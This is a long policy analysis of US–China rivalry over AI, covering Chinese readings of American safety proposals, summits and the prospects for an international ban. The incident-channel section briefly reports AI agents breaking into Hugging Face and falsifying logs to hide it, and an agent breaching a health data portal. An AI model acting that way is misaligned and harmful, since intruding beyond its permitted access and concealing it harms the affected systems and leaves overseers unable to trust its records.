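Market share is the best-supported reading of "winning". The plan defines the leader as the country with the largest ecosystem, and most of its international pillar is about selling American technology and denying it to rivals. The government's short summary, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that economic growth ultimately comes from the uses of technology. Military advantage is also an explicit aim, since the plan refers to maintaining America's "global military preeminence". The evidence that winning means being first to superintelligence is the demand for the most powerful systems and a passage about remaining the leading pioneer of AI breakthroughs,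 but neither describes a race to one decisive invention. Officials who expected superintelligence soon would probably not have treated slow adoption by hospitals as the main problem.

Supporters of a ban have some hope because Washington has not declared superintelligence a goal, and so could in principle accept a ban without giving up a declared goal. This matters less in practice, because many AI companies intend to build superintelligence, and the plan leaves the direction of research to them while removing rules that might slow them down. Washington could therefore help bring about superintelligence without aiming to.

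The race also has no defined end. The space race ended, at least in popular memory, when Americans landed on the moon, but nobody has named an equivalent event for AI. Sullivan wrote in Foreign Affairs after leaving office that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China. Without one, officials can always argue against a ban by saying that the lead is too small to risk.

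Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" makes Washington's goal harder to understand. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" and said that Americans had "just invented" it. He uses the word for AI in general, so we cannot tell from these remarks whether he wants the United States to build superintelligence in the stricter sense.

### Objections to limits

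Officials in the Trump administration have opposed limits on AI for two reasons. One is that regulation holds back a valuable technology. Vice President J.D. Vance said in Paris in February 2025, in a speech that the plan quotes, that onerous rules would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. That September the United States rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations.

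The other reason, which Vance also gave in 2025, is that if the United States paused, it might find itself behind a China that had not. A ban on both countries would answer this objection if each could check that the other was complying. But someone who accepts the first argument would still oppose the ban, because it would be a very onerous rule.

Trump has used both arguments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Trump played down the idea the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*. He then said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports. The same month he refused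 to put brakes on AI and told an audience by telephone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". In that call, which Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes, he also suggested that critics of AI were helping people who did not want to see AI happen, possibly including China.

On 24 September, the day of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump told reporters that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relays the remark from Bloomberg. If he was right about China, American policy was not the only obstacle to limits on AI. But Trump is an unreliable source on Chinese policy. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese foreign ministry said that Xi had called on both countries to prevent AI security risks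 and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

In his speech there, Trump went further than Vance had. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing global regulation "or anything to control or stifle SI" and saying "we won't allow that to happen". He attached no condition about what China did. A ban run by a council in which Washington held a veto might not count as "globalist", but it would control AI. The remarks do not bind him, since he was speaking to a summit audience and has reversed himself on chips more than once. They are still his plainest answer to the idea of international limits, and he gave it in China, at a summit Xi was hosting.

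### Guardrails and shared risks

Eleven days before that speech, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump sounded more open to guardrails. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump said the risks were manageable and "I don't mind guardrails", but added that he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was also willing to work on safeguards with the Democrats, who had just won Congress.

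His condition leaves little room for action, because he believes that the United States is ahead and that China "has no guardrails", so he thinks any American rule would help Beijing. Douthat objected that China at least had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, as Lautier recounts in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, a French article on the interview. Douthat also mentioned that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent, which Scher and colleagues think is enough to justify a halt. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, that the danger was less real than people claimed and that the Justice Department could deal with it. He also said he had told the head of one large AI company, whom he did not name, to prepare for prison.

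Prosecution can deter a company from breaking the law, but it comes after the harm, so it is no help with a disaster that nobody survives. The administration has also been fighting guardrails that states have already passed. A December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, including California's, and asks Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier concludes that Trump accepts only guardrails that have not yet been written.

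The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is also weak evidence of a change. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and it fits Trump's earlier preference for letting the industry police itself. But it does show that the administration now thinks companies owe the public some commitment on AI safety, whereas in its 2025 plan the administration asked very little of them.

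Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most substantial of these signals before he left for Shenzhen. He said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI but should manage its risks together. According to Mint, he said the new dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The 2025 plan included no such contact with Beijing and did not mention keeping humans in control, so Washington's view of the risks seems to have changed.

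Washington's aim has not changed. Nothing on Bessent's list would stop either country from training a more powerful system, and his own department had directed the writing of the chip rule that came out the same week. The Biden administration took a similar approach, which Sullivan described on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid conflict. He thinks this approach could continue even after very powerful AI arrives. On this view, talks with China are a way to make the race safer, and a government can hold them for years without considering a halt.

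A real change of aim would require an American official with the president's backing to say that the United States would accept a limit on its most powerful systems if China accepted the same one. Nobody in the administration has said this. Trump came closest in the interview, when he said he could accept rules as long as they did not put America second, because rules that bound both countries equally would meet that condition. But he was talking about domestic regulation, and in Shenzhen he rejected international rules outright.

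## How do Chinese officials and analysts read these policies?

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected international limits on AI, which fit what many of his hosts already believed about American policy. Over four years of interpreting that policy, Chinese officials and scholars may have come to believe that Washington wants lasting superiority over China, that its AI safety proposals serve that aim, and that its promises won't last. Each of these beliefs would make a ban harder to agree on. If the Chinese government only doubted American promises, it might still sign a ban with strict inspections, but if it saw safety proposals as a way to hold China back, it would suspect the inspections too.

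### Rhetoric and analysis

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what Xi privately thinks of American intentions, and nobody appears to have published a survey of Chinese officials or AI experts on the subject. The evidence comes from official statements, state press articles and scholarly work.

Official statements carry the most authority but are the least informative. They show that Beijing objects, but very little about what it thinks each measure is for. In January 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule by accusing Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). In November 2026 he made the same complaints, in nearly the same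 words, about the Trump administration's rule on rented chips (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

State newspapers are harsher and more specific. The Global Times, a nationalist daily owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, often prints what a ministry would not say. Its commentaries are a guide to the arguments the authorities are happy to see circulate, which are not necessarily government policy.

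Chinese scholars give the fullest reasoning. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, and it does commissioned research for the foreign ministry. Its scholars know the American arguments well and have some access to officials, though they cannot easily contradict the government in public. In June 2026 the centre published five essays in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States") (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

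### Does Washington want lasting superiority?

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who wrote one of the five essays, reviews American policy documents from 2016 to 2025 and concludes that Washington uses infrastructure investment and export controls to stay a full technological generation ahead. Sullivan announced a similar aim in 2022, so Lu does not need to assume a hidden motive.

Lu describes artificial general intelligence as the ultimate goal of American innovation, although the American plan never mentions it. He treats the big AI companies as part of the national strategy because the government relies on them to do the research, and several of them do have that goal. A Chinese official who reasons this way will believe that the United States is racing towards superintelligence, even though Washington has never said so. Lu's tone is not hostile, and he describes the American route of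 concentrating resources on ever stronger models and the Chinese route of spreading AI through the economy as rational choices by countries in different circumstances.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, is more worried about the consequences. She writes that the idea of winning the AI race now dominates the American debate, and that Washington now treats export controls, investment limits and technology alliances as matters of national security. If each side sees every advance in AI as a gain for one and a loss for the other, she argues, safety cooperation will become politically impossible just when both need it most. She asks Washington to stop viewing every question of AI governance as a matter of containment, but she doesn't make ending chip controls a condition for talks.

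Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection, thinks neither country is willing to yield on military AI, and that both want to change the balance in their own favour rather than merely protect what they have. He also doubts that recognising a common danger is enough to break the cycle of mutual suspicion. On his account, China would have reasons to compete even if the United States dropped its talk of dominance, which makes it harder to blame Washington for the whole rivalry.

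The Chinese press collects the most alarming American remarks. Hu Xijin, a former *Global Times* editor with a large online following, listed several in *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), which accuses the United States of trying to suffocate China. According to Hu, the CIA's deputy director called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage, and Bessent said America would have no tomorrow if China won. Hu also cited a report in which Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, discussed preventive strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching general intelligence first.

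Hu picked the remarks that suited him, and discussing a strike is different from proposing one. But the MIRI draft would also let members bomb facilities that were developing superintelligence, and a Chinese reader with Hu's list in mind is unlikely to see that clause as neutral.

In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Hu Dingkun (2026) reports that Bessent called a Chinese lead, rather than safety or unemployment, the biggest AI risk facing the United States. Hu adds that Mast cast America as the "superhero" of AI and China as the "super-villain". Bessent later became the administration's main advocate of managing AI risks together with China. The Chinese officials who deal with him on safety have presumably seen his earlier remarks.

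Chinese security officials also fear American superiority in AI as a direct threat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. The Korea Times reports that he had American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI in mind. Chen also accused certain nations of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Such fears could lead China to seek limits on everyone's models or to build equally powerful ones. Chen himself proposed tighter domestic supervision of data, algorithms, computing and military uses, according to EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026).

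Chinese writers have good reason to think Washington wants to stay ahead, since American officials say so. MIRI's draft ban would probably preserve the American lead at first, so someone who already expects Washington to seek permanent superiority could see the ban as a more respectable version of the same policy.

### Do American safety proposals serve the same aim?

The suspicion that AI safety is a cover for advantage centres on Anthropic, because the company warns loudly about AI and also wants the United States to lead. In September 2025 it barred Chinese-owned companies from its services, citing national security. Li Meng of the Global Times reported the decision under a headline that called it commercial hype. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch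 up. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) describes one of the paper's two scenarios, in which the United States stays 12 to 24 months ahead and dominates the writing of rules and standards.

Three weeks later Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause work on the most advanced models, warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes this appeal and points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Another Fudan analysis, of a policy essay by Amodei, observes that his proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. The overlap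 is real, but it doesn't show what he believes, since someone who sincerely feared AI and also ran an AI company might propose the same things.

Washington gave its Chinese critics a stronger example in June, when it used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reported that Anthropic took both models offline worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality, and compared Washington's move to Cold War tactics. Hu Dingkun argued that the United States was using the label of safety to create a technology gap and keep the best tools for itself.

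One could reply to Hu that these models can be dangerous in the wrong hands, and Chen's warnings about American hacking tools suggest that Chinese security officials agree. But restrictions based on nationality leave the tools with Americans, whose hackers Chen fears most. From Chen's position, the June order reduced the risk to the United States but not to China.

On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a semi-official social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, turned this complaint into a condition, writing that before any substantive AI talks Washington must show that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) interpreted the post as Beijing setting its terms. The condition did not hold up the dialogue for long, and it does not mention chips or the AI race.

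### The test of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for global restraint and defended American chip controls. The responses came within days and are the clearest evidence of how Beijing reacts when the two are combined.

| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | American security agencies accuse six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale |
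| 9 | China's commerce ministry rejects the charge and threatens to retaliate against sanctions, but says it is still willing to hold AI talks |
| 12 | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 13 | The Global Times calls the essay a "Cold War playbook" |
| 14 | The foreign ministry criticises "threat narratives" |
| 15 | The foreign ministry says that AI needs genuine multilateralism |

Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and he wanted companies to slow down so that safety research could keep up. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

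He reasoned that the United States can slow down only by as much as it is ahead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake it if it slowed further. In his view, a longer lead therefore gives American companies more time to spend on safety. So he argued for keeping the chip controls and asked for bans on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* (2026), a South Korean account of the dispute, sets out these steps.

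Amodei also feared that China would cheat. If democracies severely limited their own AI, and China promised to do the same but later broke the agreement, AI might by then be powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance. *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*, from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), summarises this argument and his warning against being naive.

The Global Times wrote that Amodei wanted to strangle China's access to technology, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. It concluded that the plan's real purpose was to protect American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. The commentary, reproduced in *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), also acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI and calls it a problem for all humanity. It adds that no slowdown could work without China, because Chinese AI is too important to leave out. Amodei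 agrees that a slowdown must include China. The dispute is over whether the United States can try to contain China while asking it to cooperate on a slowdown.

The Decoder, a Western technology site, had already used the phrase "Cold War playbook" about an essay Amodei wrote in June.

Guo Jiakun gave a much shorter reply for the foreign ministry. He said that AI concerned the common welfare of humanity, and that spreading threat narratives and engaging in confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global governance, according to *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) on 法治网, the website of China's Legal Daily. The Associated Press translated "threat narratives" as "fearmongering", which could suggest that Beijing was dismissing fears about AI itself. In the Legal Daily's version, the question was about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat, so Guo probably meant narratives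 about China. But Xinhua's version of the question, in Wu and Cao's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), begins with the calls to slow down, so he may also have meant fears about AI itself. On either reading, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

On 13 September, Hu Xijin denied that Amodei had discovered any sense of responsibility to humanity. A day later, in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), he accepted that Amodei wanted to remove real dangers, but said Amodei also wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. Hu argued that AI is embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, so people should ask how Washington might use a slowdown as well as what it would do for safety. He also remarked that even Altman had not publicly attacked China's open models. This suggests that the measures against China angered Hu more than the idea of slowing down.

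Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described Beijing's difficulty by asking, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### How much the episode proves

Chinese officials and state media objected to restraint combined with containment. Their replies do not show whether Beijing would have accepted restraint on its own, because nobody offered it. Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace without endorsing the measures against China, but neither made a proposal to Beijing. Amodei, who runs a company, could not make an official one, and Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown the next day. The foreign ministry had no offer to consider, so Guo could criticise the essay without turning one down.

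Beijing also gave no credit for the part of the essay that restrained an American company. Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own staff, whatever others did. This resembles the disclosure and auditing that Yuyuantantian had demanded two weeks earlier, but neither the Global Times commentary nor Guo's reply mentioned it. One company's small, voluntary first move evidently did not outweigh the controls that accompanied it. The American government has not tried a binding first move, which might have fared better.

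AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that much of the earlier Chinese media coverage of Western writing on AI safety was sympathetic. One article called Amodei "gentle and elegant" while discussing an essay in which he portrayed the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. In April 2026, several Chinese sites carried a commentary on US Senator Bernie Sanders that stressed his fears of extinction and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

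Chinese editors probably wouldn't have published the Sanders commentary if they objected to slowing AI as such. But Amodei was treated kindly even though he was already one of the best-known supporters of chip controls, which counts against the view that containment explains the anger in September. Timing probably mattered. The September essay appeared four days after the distillation charges and less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. It also had the backing of rival AI companies' leaders. These circumstances gave Chinese officials more reason to resist an American agenda in public, whatever they thought of the argument.

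The episode supports a modest version of the claim that dominance policy makes a ban less likely. Containment gives Chinese opponents of restraint an easy argument and forces its supporters to explain why they are helping a rival. How often that argument decides policy in Beijing is unknown.

### Will American promises last?

In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, one of the measures Amodei had asked for. Guo called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", a standard Chinese term for applying American law abroad. He also said it departed from the consensus the two sides had reached (背離雙方達成的共識, as reported by the Hong Kong news site etnet). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

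The accusation of a broken promise is serious, but the remarks quoted in the press do not identify the promise. The two leaders had agreed to keep trade relations stable, and a truce that cut tariffs in 2025 was due to expire in January 2027. It is unclear whether they had also reached an understanding about remote access to chips. In the statement that made the accusation, the commerce ministry also asked Washington to "return to the right track" of consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi received Trump two days later, so Beijing was evidently still willing to deal with a government it accused of bad faith.

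Chinese scholars differ about the cause. Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the rule hasty and attributed it to domestic pressure and power struggles between American departments, an explanation close to that of American lawyers and journalists. Such causes could be worse for a treaty than deliberate deceit, because a president who means what he says may still lose control of the policy to Congress or to a scandal, and personal trust between leaders would not prevent that.

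He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had caused. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful, and thought that Trump's basic approach to China had survived the Republican defeat in the midterm elections. Both remarks appeared in the newspaper's account of the Shenzhen meeting (2026). The Chinese press had good reason to be polite that day.

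Fudan University's analysts had noticed a similar pattern around the Beijing summit in May. Before the summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, and a House committee advanced the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. Anthropic published its paper on American leadership during the summit. The analysts list these together, although a White House office, a congressional committee and a private company each acted for their own reasons. Chinese analysts may well understand American politics in detail and still conclude that the source of a restriction makes little difference to the Chinese companies it affects.

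China's conduct is better evidence than any of these remarks. Beijing's hesitation over the H200 suggests that it did not expect the offer to last, and holding back left Chinese companies with less computing power. Beijing may also have wanted to protect Huawei's market, so the hesitation is an imprecise measure of distrust. But it is the only case here in which China gave up something substantial by acting on its suspicion.

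### What China has done in response

The Chinese government has responded mainly by reducing its exposure to these policies. It has kept developing its own chips, and Hu Dingkun presents China's open models as another product of self-reliance under the American blockade. Beijing also retaliated in the spring of 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which American manufacturers need. Lee thinks each government now wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it. That aim conflicts with the MIRI draft's limits on chip research.

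The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by an American critic of chip controls, argues that the controls have blocked progress towards an international safety regime. The timing of events only partly supports this argument. The article also describes a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, at which China presented a new network of AI safety organisations. The controls may have limited what the two governments could agree on, but they did not stop China from building institutions for dialogue.

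China has responded diplomatically with a competing account of what AI governance is for. In July 2025, days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, a conference in Shanghai adopted China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025).

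The contrast was useful to Beijing, but the Chinese plan was probably not a reply to the American one. China holds the conference every year and had already published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The plan also had aims beyond safety. Lu reads it as part of China's effort to build general AI capabilities into both industrial policy and diplomacy.

Beijing has since raised the project's status. Xi himself gave the opening speech at the July 2026 conference and set out four points on global governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年7月17日)* (2026). That summer China launched the organisation with about thirty countries. Before the conference, spokeswoman Mao Ning had described the organisation's purpose as an "open, equal, fair, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", as quoted in Global Times'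 *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026). "Non-discriminatory" is aimed at American export controls, and the emphasis is on giving more countries access to AI. The organisation might one day host talks on limiting AI, but its members joined in the hope of gaining more access to it.

The choice of forum is another obstacle to a ban. On 15 September the foreign ministry said that no single country or company could produce an effective solution to AI's problems. Trump rejects all global regulation and would presumably find a deal between two governments easier to accept than a world body. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua favours practical cooperation between China and the United States on AI risks, but stresses that he is not proposing a "G2", or joint rule by two great powers. Beijing might like the veto that the MIRI draft offers it, but its officials have told developing countries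 for three years that AI governance should belong to everyone.

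## What have the two governments agreed on AI while competing?

Chinese officials have called American chip policy containment for four years, and for more than half of that time they have also been talking to American officials about AI. Washington kept its chip controls in force throughout the talks, so their results are a fair sample of what the two governments can agree on while both keep competing.

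### Talks under Biden

President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls seven months before the Geneva meeting. According to McGuire, American experts discussed the risks of AI there while Chinese diplomats protested against the controls.

The two governments' own summaries partly support his account. The Chinese foreign ministry described a professional and constructive exchange on AI risks, but said China had firmly objected to American restrictions. The White House said the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. McGuire favours strict controls and is not neutral, but Beijing itself publicised the protest. Neither government announced an agreement, and they held no second round while Biden was president.

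Biden and Xi met in Peru that November and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words. It is still the only promise both have put in writing about how they will use AI, as opposed to when they will next talk.

The promise required little of either government, because neither had said it wanted to leave that decision to a machine. It included no inspections and no rule about how far AI may advise the people who decide. But relations were poor when they made it. Beijing had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that summer, and about two weeks after the meeting the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to high-bandwidth memory. Neither government has withdrawn the promise.

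### The summits in Beijing and Washington

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Trump had recently loosened export controls, and Commerce was approving H200 licences at the time, although a House committee was working to tighten the controls. Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reason to hold talks even if they never lead to an agreement, and China could learn about American AI in the same way.

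The first session took place four months later in New York, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led it, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators run the new talks, which can therefore benefit from a trade truce and could suffer if it ended.

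After Trump and Xi met on 24 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the account from China's State Council.

| | White House | State Council |
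|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two versions are nearly identical apart from the name. SI is only the Trump administration's word for AI in general, so the two governments had agreed to discuss the same thing.

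Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence". The State Council's version does not confirm this, and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting two months later still referred to AI. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that American and Chinese summaries of a joint agreement can differ.

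The two sides differ more seriously about what the dialogue is for. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A commentary from the state news site China Economic Net, which the Beijing portal Qianlong republished on 1 October, expresses hope that the dialogue will help write global rules and bring the two countries' researchers and industries closer together. It also criticizes technology and trade barriers. Washington wants to limit the dialogue to AI's dangers, while at least some in Beijing would like to use it to loosen controls on technology and trade.

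### What an incident channel would need

The channel is the most practical thing the leaders agreed on in September. Newspapers compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Neither government has defined what counts as an incident, though before the summit American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

Recent events had given both governments a reason to want one. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an American attack or an accident.

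Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. Washington has made little progress on the first step, since the administration relies on a voluntary accord with the companies.

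Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would meet it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of anything involving nuclear command systems.

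A low threshold would produce more warnings, but the other side would learn something from each one about what a company's systems can do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Any inspection system for a ban would have the same problem on a larger scale, because inspectors see far more than a government chooses to put in a message. If the channel worked for a few years, that would be modest evidence that the two governments can share embarrassing facts about AI.

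### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Washington had announced its rule on chips in foreign data centres three days earlier, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures.

Most of what the public knows about the result comes from American officials talking to television reporters. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would require a person to approve a machine's decision to shoot down a single drone, and the second probably would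 not.

The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) differs again, giving only Xi's general call for safety and human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. According to the Czech article, it is also unclear what counts as human involvement, since a commander might approve a whole operation or confirm every strike. Neither government has clarified this or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

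No written statement from the talks includes the military promise, VOA reports. The two leaders could have written it down, since on the same day they and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, published a joint declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Shenzhen promise covers many more decisions than the Biden-Xi promise on nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker evidence of what China accepted.

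Trump also spoke of guardrails, telling NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day, he called them "joint guardrails". He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super", but gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiators would draft them. NPR's report, published by KJZZ as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), treats the announcement as a new position for Trump.

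The idea of guardrails between the two governments is new, and it does not contradict Trump's rejection of global regulation, since it involves only two countries. A ban would also start from such guardrails. But the term could mean a limit on how large a system either country may train, or only a promise to keep exchanging telephone numbers. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump repeated at the same press conference that whoever wins the race wins. In that article, the trade scholar Cui Fan concludes that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent had said much the same to CNBC, calling the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

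### Did the talks survive the new chip rule?

The Shenzhen meeting suggests that Beijing did not make AI talks conditional on the end of containment. Xi could have cancelled the meeting or refused to discuss AI in response to the chip rule, which has reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. Instead, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In Geneva, the Chinese side had protested against them and publicised the protest.

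The two governments also held the first session of a working group on farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

The AI dialogue is harder to follow. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. Taiwan's United Daily News wrote that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November, but its dates may be unreliable, since the same article puts the deadline in the fourth quarter while both official versions say November. On 24 November, an essay on the Chinese magazine Caixin's website still described the session as due that month.

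Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the session took place. The exchange in Shenzhen may have counted as the November session, or the session may have been held quietly or delayed, possibly by Beijing over the chip rule. The presidents kept talking about AI after the chip rule, but we don't know whether their officials did.

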